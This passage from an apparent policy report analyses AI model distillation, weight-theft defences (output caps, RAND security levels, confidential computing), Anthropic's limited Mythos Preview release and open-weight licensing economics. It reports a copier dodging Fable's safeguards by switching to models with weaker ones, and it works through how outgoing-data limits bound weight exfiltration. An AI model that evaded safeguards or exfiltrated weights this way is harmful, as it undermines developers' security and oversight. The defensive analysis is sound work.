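Z.ai's experience is the best evidence for this view. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Anthropic's best public model but moved some of the copying to a competitor. Anthropic built them to prevent cyberattacks, and they can also hinder honest security researchers.

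Slowing a copier down may require blocking nearly all of its requests. If Anthropic had stopped 99% of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, about 1.5 million would have got through. At Lambert's rate, they would contain

1.5 million × 9,400 to 25,000 ≈ 14 billion to 38 billion tokens

This is several times what it took to distill R1. Copying a current model's agent skills probably takes more data than that, and the copier needs fresh data whenever the original improves. Even so, halving the volume of copying would probably achieve very little.

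Copied abilities can also spread without further access to the closed model. Once one developer has trained a model on Claude's answers and published the weights, others can train on that model's answers instead, and a ban on Chinese customers doesn't prevent this. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes this kind of second-hand learning in the US, where Thinking Machines used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model.

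Penalties might deter a company even if it could easily replace a banned account. According to Huxiu's commentary, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, forbids distillation because of TikTok's long political struggle in the US. If that is right, the threat of losing foreign business has already deterred one large developer. Anthropic made a similar case to the senators, noting that Alibaba does business in the US and that its shares trade in New York.

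So far, the US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026, the White House promised to share information with developers and explore ways to hold copiers accountable, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish them. In mid-June, according to Uren, the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid conflict with Beijing. Blacklisting might not have cut DeepSeek off from US models because, CNAS found, the Commerce Department did not treat answering API requests as a controlled export.

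Courts have played a smaller part. Anthropic announced no lawsuits against the three developers when it accused them in February. Microsoft sued a group of resellers in December 2024 for selling stolen access to OpenAI's models, but its complaint concerned fake sexual images, not distillation. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that a judgment against the resellers that copiers use would be hard to enforce.

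## Limits on where a model runs and who may use it

Blocking suspicious accounts does not stop a thief who breaks into a data centre and copies the weights, so developers limit where they keep the weights, which employees can reach them and how much data can leave the building. They can also limit who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Developers can lose customers by imposing either kind of limit.

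### Why a bigger business is easier to rob

A developer with more customers needs more copies of its model, because each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. It usually also needs more data centres and staff to run them, which gives a thief more ways in. It also sends out more data, so a stolen file is easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

One defence is to limit how much data can leave a site. Weights take up far more space than text, so a low limit makes theft slow. But the limit can't be lower than the amount of text customers need.

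As an invented illustration, take a model with 816 billion weights stored at one byte each, which fills 816 GB. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a site that sends out 10 billion tokens a day sends about 40 GB. At that rate, the weights would take

816 GB ÷ 40 GB per day ≈ 20 days

A site that sends out a trillion tokens a day could emit the same file in about five hours.

| | Smaller site | Busier site |
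|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent per day | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Text sent per day | 40 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Time to send the weights, using all of this capacity | 20 days | 5 hours |
| Time using only spare capacity equal to a quarter of normal traffic | 82 days | 20 hours |
| Time using all the capacity, if the site compresses its text to a tenth and lowers the ceiling to match | 204 days | 2 days |

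A thief who used all the capacity would be noticed because customers would have none, but one who used only the spare capacity might go undetected for longer. The security team would have weeks to catch either thief at the smaller site, but less than a day at the busier one.

The last row of the table is based on a proposal by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) in *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*. They estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a ceiling on outgoing data would by itself delay a thief by roughly one day. Compressing the text allows a lower ceiling. A language model can predict much of what comes next in a text, so the software only has to send corrections to the predictions. Rinberg and colleagues used this method to shrink chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size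 without changing the words the recipient gets.

More extreme compression makes the answers worse. In one experiment, the weaker model Claude Haiku drafted an answer, asked the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revised the draft. Only the ten replies would have to leave the guarded site. The revisions closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, so customers would lose much of the stronger model's advantage. Rinberg and colleagues say the method isn't ready for commercial use.

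A ceiling on outgoing data gives little protection to small files. Firms that fine-tune a model often store their changes as an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. At a site that sends out 0.7 GB a day, a thief could take such a file in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND and Irregular, 2024) defines five levels of security, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

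| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who uses them |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights only on servers, and prevent or regularly search for copies that break the security rules |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places and cap the number of staff with access |
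| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolate the machines that hold weights and limit their output with hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the weights off from outside networks, or seal them in special tamper-proof devices |

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of their model weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

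The fewer sites a developer uses, the higher each site's ceiling on outgoing data must be. A developer could serve a trillion tokens a day from 100 small sites, each with a daily ceiling of 40 GB, but it would have to guard all 100. Serving them all from one site would require a ceiling of 4 TB a day, which would let a thief there take the weights in an afternoon.

Staff limits affect research more than sales. At level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on what they can take out. It suggests giving at most 50 people direct access on an isolated network and letting at most 20 make copies. Much of the software researchers use to debug models or study how they work requires full access to the weights, so researchers would have to replace it or use it only on the isolated network. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless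 the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

At level 4, RAND suggests limiting a protected site's output to a small part of the size of the weights, such as 5% a year. For the model in the illustration, that is

816 GB × 5% ≈ 41 GB a year

The smaller site would use up its yearly allowance in about a day and the busier one in 15 minutes. RAND also recommends assuming that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. That assumption would halve the allowance again.

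A developer might avoid the problem by treating each server as a separate protected unit, which RAND permits. A server producing 700 tokens per second around the clock sends out about 88 GB a year, or 9 GB if compressed to a tenth of its size. That is within the limit, but a thief who controlled many servers could take a different part of the file from each. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about whether developers could adopt output limits without much harm to legitimate use, and some expected severe harm.

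Level 4 also limits where a model can run. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its requirements, though a more specialised one might. A developer at this level could therefore lose access to many of the data centres its customers already use.

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now use proven technology to build level 5 sites for running finished models. It recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, because their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them less suitable for general use. Fixed software would be especially awkward for a commercial developer that updates its service every few weeks.

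A developer that adopted the highest security levels on its own would also have to compete with rivals that hadn't. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, reaching level 5 while staying productive and competitive would take unprecedented coordination among AI companies, data centres and governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem.

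Guarding weights is easier than guarding the research behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to research methods, which a thief might learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. At the top two levels, developers might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to talk to each other about their methods, while weights are a file that a developer can lock away.

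### What Anthropic has reported

In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls it had introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said they were meant to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights and using the model without safeguards, particularly for help with weapons of mass destruction. The controls were not designed to stop the most capable state attackers.

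One control limited the data leaving the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called the limit "preliminary" and said it expected to lower it until stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The limit forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which unexpectedly helped it detect and respond to attacks.

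Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also tightened its reviews of changes to sensitive code, using Claude to help with routine ones, and said it had done this "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It published no measurements of the effect on velocity, and the statement doesn't cover the other controls.

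The clearest cost Anthropic disclosed is staff. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic would have needed some of them anyway to protect customers' data, so that figure overstates the extra cost of guarding weights.

Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent protections, including audit logs, penetration tests and safeguards against dishonest staff. Large cloud companies can meet these conditions more easily than small local data centres, so customers who need a local host may have fewer to choose from.

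### Encrypting weights on other people's machines

Confidential computing could let a developer run a model at more sites without trusting their owners. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's owner can't read. Before the hardware receives the keys, it must prove which software it is running. A developer could then run a closed model in a customer's building, which some firms need for legal or privacy reasons.

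RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, but RAND did not consider it ready for production. It also warned that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, which matters if the customer has physical possession of the machine.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The slowdown was about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software.

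Much of that difference comes from how the software sends instructions to the chips. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and a model needs many instructions for every token. In a simplified test with 181 instructions per step, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the instructions, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

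Even with bundling, encrypting traffic between chips slows models down. One large model ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight. Training, which involves more of this traffic, slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of this technology, and tested a single server. A model as large as Kimi K3 may need several servers for commercial use, and encrypting the traffic between them could add to the slowdown.

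Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger performance overhead on an older chip. They work for Anonym, part of Mozilla, and tested two fairly small models on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second without protection | 1,459 | 994 |
| Tokens per second with protection | 1,239 | 820 |
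| Fall in output | 15% | 17% |
| Extra capacity needed to make up for it | 18% | 21% |
| Increase in the wait for the first token | 22% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues advise firms with similar machines to start by reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They also found that the larger model reached its maximum output with fewer simultaneous users when the protection was on.

Dugan's comparison uses a server that rents for $27,800 a month. At that price, 21% more capacity would cost about $5,800 a month, and making up for a 3% slowdown would cost less than $900. A bank that can't send its records to an outside company might pay either amount for a better model. The slowdown therefore seems less likely to prevent sales than doubts about whether the protection works, which neither study tested.

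### The limited release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* put the number of organisations at more than 40, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* put it at about 50. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in important software.

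The stated reason was the risk of hacking. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and the computing power for the 1,000 runs that uncovered it cost $20,000. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out Firefox's other layers of defence, and most successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla has since fixed.

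A week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities, for vetted users only. The ordinary GPT-5.4 had been on sale since March, so most OpenAI customers lacked access only to a specialised version, whereas Anthropic's customers could not use its best model for any kind of work.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable's safeguards pass certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, remained limited to a small group.

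Anthropic acknowledged that Fable would also redirect some legitimate scientific and security requests to a weaker model. A biologist could therefore pay for Anthropic's best public model without always getting answers from it. The later Claude Opus 5 redirects cybersecurity requests less often and no longer redirects biology or chemistry requests, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*.

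### Other reasons to limit access

Commentators suggested several commercial reasons for the limited release of Mythos Preview. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) argues that copiers can't distill a model they can't reach. The copying that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-linked operators that spring presumably involved public Claude models. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore didn't stop the copying, but it probably kept the copiers from getting the best answers.

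The same article suggests that limited releases can steer customers towards a developer's own products. Applications such as Cursor let a firm switch between different companies' models, but they can't offer a model their makers have no access to. A firm that wants the newest Claude might then choose Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, some analysts thought Anthropic simply wanted publicity. The limited release did get the attention of at least one Asian bank, whose board summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could join the programme.

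There is better evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had lowered customers' usage limits for Claude at busy times. A leaked draft announcement described the new model as "very expensive for us to serve". Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Understanding AI points out that the model was most useful for tasks lasting many hours, which use huge numbers of tokens.

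A developer might turn customers away because it lacks hardware or because it fears its model could be copied, but more computing power would solve only the first problem.

| Limit | What triggers it | Would more computing power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower usage limits for Claude at busy times | The time and the amount of use | Yes |
| Mythos Preview for selected organisations | The customer's identity and purpose | Probably not, since Anthropic also wanted safeguards first |
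| GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users | The customer's identity | Probably not, since OpenAI already sold GPT-5.4 widely |
| Fable 5 passing distillation requests to Opus 4.8 | The content of the request | No |

Of these four limits, only the treatment of distillation requests is clearly meant to prevent copying. For Mythos Preview, the timing fits Anthropic's stated reason, because the company released Fable once it had safeguards it considered adequate. But Anthropic had also announced deals for more computing power, so the timing doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power as the reason. Any protection against distillation may have been a welcome side effect.

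### Lost use, lost sales and what rivals gained

For nine weeks, most customers couldn't use Anthropic's best model. The selected organisations could use it only for cybersecurity, so nobody outside Anthropic got its full benefit for ordinary software or research. Some security experts argued that a wider release would have made the world safer by letting every defender use the model to look for flaws.

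Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it gave up. If its machines were already full, the loss may have been small. Suppose that each Mythos token takes five times as much computing power as an Opus token, in line with the prices. The same machines could then produce either

100 million Opus tokens × $25 per million = $2,500

or 20 million Mythos tokens × $125 per million = $2,500

Selling Mythos would have displaced an equal value of Opus sales. But Fable 5 launched at only twice the price of Opus, although outside estimates put its abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also needed only twice as much computing power as Opus, the machines could have earned $6,250 from it, provided enough customers would pay the higher price. The lost revenue therefore depends on running costs, which Anthropic keeps private, and on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Axios reports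 that the company never formally planned to make this version generally available.

Rivals had a chance to gain customers while Mythos Preview was off the market. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the leading closed model on Epoch's index at the end of May, so a customer who wanted the highest-scoring model on sale would have gone to OpenAI. The sales records show no clear resulting loss to Anthropic. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models gained token share over those months, but Google lost the most share, and Anthropic still received most of the spending in July. The government order took Fable offline three days after its release, which makes it hard to compare sales before and after.

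Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. On general tests, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later version of Fable about seven months after the April announcement. Holding back Mythos Preview for nine weeks therefore used up a large part of the time Anthropic could have sold it without a cheap rival.

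### Whether open models could already do the same

Within days of the announcement, the security firm AISLE reported that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, including some decades-old ones. If those models could do everything Mythos Preview did, the limited release would have denied customers a useful product without keeping any capability from hackers.

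AISLE's test covered only part of the task. Its researchers gave the models pieces of code that they already knew contained the flaws. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs by itself and then built attacks to confirm what it found. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, told Nolan that finding the flaws was the hard part, because they lie among millions of lines of code.

A hacker could split a program into pieces and show each one to a small model, but would have to sort through false alarms. For example, if a program had 10,000 pieces, one of them contained a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the hacker would get about 100 false reports along with the real one, and would need skill or a better model to tell them apart. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that smaller models may achieve comparable results, but only with more skill,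 careful prompting and better tools.

AISLE's result shows that withholding Mythos Preview could not keep every part of its hacking ability from the public. It doesn't show that open models were a substitute for the whole product, and AISLE didn't test the other work that customers might have wanted from Mythos. In the later British and American government tests, the strongest US models often gained full control of browser software, while Kimi K3, released more than three months after Mythos Preview, never did.

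## What companies have done and how their rivals responded

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most customers for nine weeks, but other developers have made longer-lasting choices about openness. These choices are evidence of what companies believe is profitable. A developer knows its own running costs, customers and plans, and loses money if it misjudges them, but it can still be wrong and may not publish its real reasons. Companies that changed their policy are the most informative, because much of the rest of their business stayed the same.

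### Meta's return to open weights

Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and published a series of Llama models, the last in April 2025. A year later it released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, 2026, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3.

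On October 15, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a change of direction, but the change was only partial because Meta kept Muse Wonder, a stronger model it had unveiled a few days earlier, closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that on standard tests Muse Wonder trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly equalled the best models from OpenAI and Google.

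Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the open release. Meta wants everyone to have access to the best models, and it thinks open releases help advance safety research across the field. The first reason does not explain why Meta withheld Muse Wonder.

Habibi's theory about leads explains the difference better. Lambert places Muse Spark Open above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Customers could already download all four rivals, so few would have paid a premium for Muse Spark Open as a closed model. Meta hesitated over version 1.3, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, considered better than any Chinese model. It withheld Muse Wonder, which had the largest lead over open rivals.

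Fear of misuse could produce the same pattern. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others would run it without Meta's safeguards. Lambert thinks the model is probably version 1.2 with this training added. If so, the training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point.

The release helped American open-weight models catch up with Chinese ones but did not put them ahead. Lambert estimates that the gap between the best models from each country shrank by about half. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

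Lambert also observes that Western open-weight models are used far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. If that holds for Muse Spark Open, some American firms have been using Chinese models mainly because no comparable Western model was available to download.

Customers can also use Muse Spark Open in ways they can't use Muse Wonder. Seven outside services offered it on the first day, and Meta showed it running on two desktop computers. At one byte each, the model's 816 billion weights take up 816 GB, which fits in the two machines' combined 1,024 GB of memory.

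### Publishing some models and withholding others

OpenAI similarly divided its range in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. The gpt-oss licence is permissive, so firms that need a copy can use and resell the model freely.

Amazon has a different reason to publish model weights. It rents out computing power, so it can earn money whenever customers run its open-weight model, Ergo, on its machines. Amazon would have struggled to charge a high price for Ergo itself, which was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out in December 2026.

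Alibaba also has a cloud business, but has kept some of its strongest models closed. It withheld Qwen3-Max in 2025, published Qwen3.8 in August 2026, and then launched Qwen4-Max in November without its weights, as Bloomberg reported. Interconnected, a technology blog, suggests that Alibaba offers its most advanced models only on its own cloud to earn revenue and get customers used to the platform. A cloud business can therefore be a reason to publish a model, because that brings in more users, or to withhold it, because users then have to rent Alibaba's machines.

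Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that Kimi models were cheap and good at coding. The later models were also much better than the first, so openness doesn't fully explain their success. But open weights let programmers try an unknown company's model through a familiar American host, without trusting the company with their code.

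Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits Habibi's theory less well. Interconnects ranked Moonshot third among all developers in July 2026, ahead of every other company that published its best model's weights. Under that theory, a developer with such a lead should be inclined to withhold its weights. Moonshot had two reasons to publish them anyway. It was so short of computing power that it had to stop accepting new subscribers after the launch, and its licence would let it charge other companies for hosting the model.

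### Selling first and publishing later

A developer can sell a model for a while before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this for 11 days with Kimi K3. It also sold Kimi K3.1 Pro first, releasing the model on October 23, 2026, and publishing the weights on November 4.

During those 12 days, nobody could buy K3.1 Pro from a competing host that ran its own copy. Moonshot's annual revenue rate had passed $300 million in June. At that rate, 12 days of sales bring in

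$300 million × 12 ÷ 365 ≈ $10 million

Moonshot's president said that the company's business revenue grew several-fold after K3, so its sales during the 12 days before other hosts could offer the model may have been in the tens of millions. Some customers would have bought from Moonshot even if other hosts had been available, so the delay accounts for only part of those sales. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would sell about $1 billion in 12 days.

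An exclusive period is also worth less to a company that can't serve all its customers. When Moonshot turned away new subscribers in July, other hosts could have served them if they had had the weights.

Some of the delay before the weights are published may be preparation. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from the Chinese news service Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), reports that DigitalOcean had to choose hardware, adapt its software to the model and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks before it could sell Kimi K3. Another host, Modal, worked with Moonshot so that it could offer the model on the day the weights came out. The delay also gives a developer time to negotiate contracts with hosts.

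Meta waited longer. If Lambert is right that Muse Spark Open is based on version 1.2, Meta published it at least six weeks after version 1.2 first appeared. By then Meta had released version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, so the published model did not compete directly with its best models.

A company can lose attention by waiting to release a model's weights. The French company Mistral, which built its reputation on open-weight models in 2023, announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 before releasing the weights. Reflection also announced its model's scores before releasing the weights. Meta then published the weights of a stronger model before either company had published its own. The delay probably matters more to companies like these, which need outside developers to adopt their models, than to a company that already has more customers than it can serve.

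### Licences that charge competing hosts

Several developers have begun releasing their newest models under licences that let people copy a model but limit who may sell it, as Lambert's Harvard lecture and article describe.

| Model | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright notice |
| gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 | Keep the copyright notice and meet a few similar terms |
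| GLM-5.3 | Companies above $10 billion need a security review |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and some uses are off limits |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts above $20 million in any 12 months need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies above $20 million a month need a separate licence, products must display "Built with Muse", and some uses are off limits |

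Z.ai tightened its terms between GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3, after only requiring large products to display the model's name for Kimi K2. These changes would be expected if developers have more to lose by giving away stronger models. Google instead dropped the restrictions on its earlier Gemma models, but Gemma is not its best model.

#### How the thresholds work

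The K3 licence applies to any company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has total revenue above $20 million over 12 months. That revenue can come from any source, so a host that earns $25 million from other models and $100,000 from K3 still needs an agreement. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A company that runs K3 for its own staff pays nothing.

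The Muse threshold is twelve times as high, at $20 million a month according to Lambert. Meta's licence conditions also cover the model's outputs, so a company that trains another model on answers from Muse Spark Open may be bound by them. This leaves the legal status of distillation unclear, even though anyone can download the weights.

Moonshot wants a substantial payment from hosts. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, it was asking the three largest American cloud companies in August 2026 for up to 30% of the revenue they would earn from K3. At the standard price of $15 per million output tokens, this would give Moonshot

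$15 × 30% = $4.50

and leave the host $10.50 to cover its costs and profit. Suppose, as an invented figure, that running the model costs $7 per million output tokens. Moonshot would earn $8 by selling them itself, so hosts would have to sell about 1.8 times as many tokens to bring it the same profit. But Moonshot would need no additional chips for those sales, and chips were what it lacked.

The payment also limits how far hosts can cut prices. A host with costs of $7 could sell at $7 without losing money if it paid Moonshot nothing. If it owed 30%, it would have to charge at least

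$7 ÷ 0.7 = $10

Tencent Tech found that hosts charged unusually similar prices for K3, although their hardware and software differ. It found no evidence that Moonshot sets those prices. A payment that all hosts make to Moonshot could be part of the reason, as could high running costs. Either way, customers get less of the price competition that open weights normally bring.

#### Whether anyone enforces them

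Lambert writes that these licences are largely untested in court and that almost nobody complies with the branding rules. He expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations, and many companies will probably ignore its terms.

Hosts have taken the payment rules more seriously. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese company Chinasoft announced one in July. A host has good reasons to sign even without a lawsuit. Moonshot can see that the host is selling the model, and the host may want early access to the next one. These agreements show that a developer can collect money from open weights, but not how much.

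Breaches are harder to detect when a company builds the model into its own product. Cursor based Composer 2 on a Kimi model, which became public only after an independent programmer recognised the model. Checking payments is difficult even with willing hosts. In the talks with the American cloud companies, the unresolved questions included how to audit the number of tokens sold.

A contract also creates a political risk. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that American courts might not let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. The government could ban a commercial agreement with Moonshot much more easily, so Moonshot has made itself easier to keep out of the market by asking hosts for money.

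### What open and closed developers earn

The leading closed developers earn far more than the leading open-weight ones. The table shows annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The OpenAI figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, and most of the figures for Chinese developers come from LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese business report from September 2026.

| Developer | Policy for its best models | Annualised revenue | Date in 2026 |
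|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withholds the weights | About $50 billion | End of November |
| Anthropic | Withholds the weights | $30 billion | Early April |
| Z.ai | Publishes the weights | $1.6 billion | August |
| MiniMax | Publishes the weights | More than $800 million | August |
| Moonshot | Publishes the weights | More than $300 million | June |

DeepSeek has not released a comparable figure. It reportedly took in about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, ten times its revenue for all of 2025.

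Annualised figures can make a company's revenue look higher than it is if they are based on an unusually good month. Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, about $142 million. Doubling that gives $284 million a year, less than a fifth of the annualised $1.6 billion it announced in August. Z.ai may have grown that fast, but LatePost points out that companies use "ARR" to mean either recurring revenue from subscriptions or all recent sales projected over a year. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax has made clear which it means.

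#### Why the gap says little about openness

All three open-weight developers in the table are Chinese, and both closed ones are American. Some Western customers won't send data to a Chinese company, and US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders estimate that China is about two years behind the United States in computing power.

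Differences in money and computing power could by themselves account for most of the gap, leaving little that only openness can explain. Anthropic's $30 billion is 12.5 times the combined revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax. In 2025, it spent more than ten times as much on computing power as those two companies combined. The figures don't cover exactly the same periods, and revenue both pays for computing power and depends on it.

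Revenue also leaves out what open-weight models are worth to hosts and to firms that run their own copies.

Investors seem to think that publishing weights can be a viable business. LatePost reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion in July 2026, and that it was then seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* that the company told investors it was preparing to go public. The $35 billion valuation was more than 100 times June's annualised revenue, so investors must expect Moonshot to earn far more later, whether from payments by hosts, from its own service or by closing future models.

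### Price cuts and releases aimed at a leader

Open-weight models sell at very different prices. Fortune (2026) listed July prices per million output tokens of $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Claude Fable. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it charged $10, a third less than for K3. Moonshot was the only seller of K3.1 Pro at the time, so competition from other hosts can't explain the lower price. Competition from rival models, lower running costs or a wish to win customers before publishing the weights might explain it.

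Closed developers have mostly responded to open-weight competition by offering cheaper models while keeping their best ones expensive. OpenAI, for example, sells GPT-5-Nano and GPT-6 Luna for simple work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at twice the price of Opus, while open-weight models were rapidly gaining token share. Competition from those models had evidently not forced Anthropic to charge less for a new leading model.

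It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to open-weight models. Closed developers also compete with each other, and every developer's costs fall as its methods improve, so a cheap closed model would make sense for OpenAI even if nobody published weights.

Early in 2026, Interconnects predicted that people who depend on coding agents would keep paying for the best closed models, while open-weight models became a cheap commodity. Later sales records largely support this. Interconnects also expected closed developers to delay offering their best models through APIs, partly to save computing power and prevent distillation. The limited release of Mythos Preview is one example, though Anthropic gave hacking risks as its reason.

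#### Publishing weights to weaken a rival

A company can publish a model to reduce what a competitor earns. Lambert's lecture describes a traditional version of this strategy, in which a company makes the products that go with its own as cheap as possible. Meta, for example, sells advertising, so it loses little if AI models become cheap, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose a lot.

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five explanations for Chinese releases, including a drive to undermine American developers' revenue, lower training costs and a desire for international prestige. Brookings, an American research organisation, agrees that Chinese models challenge American companies' business, because they offer roughly 90% of the capability at a fraction of the cost.

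Chinese developers may not have intended to reduce American revenue, even if their releases did. They had other reasons to release weights, since they needed users and feedback and lacked the chips to serve everyone themselves. Moonshot's request for 30% of hosts' revenue suggests that it wants the market for models to be profitable, not just cheaper. DeepSeek's low prices and permissive licences fit a price war better, but they would also suit a company that cares more about research and reputation than about immediate income.

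### American companies that use Chinese models

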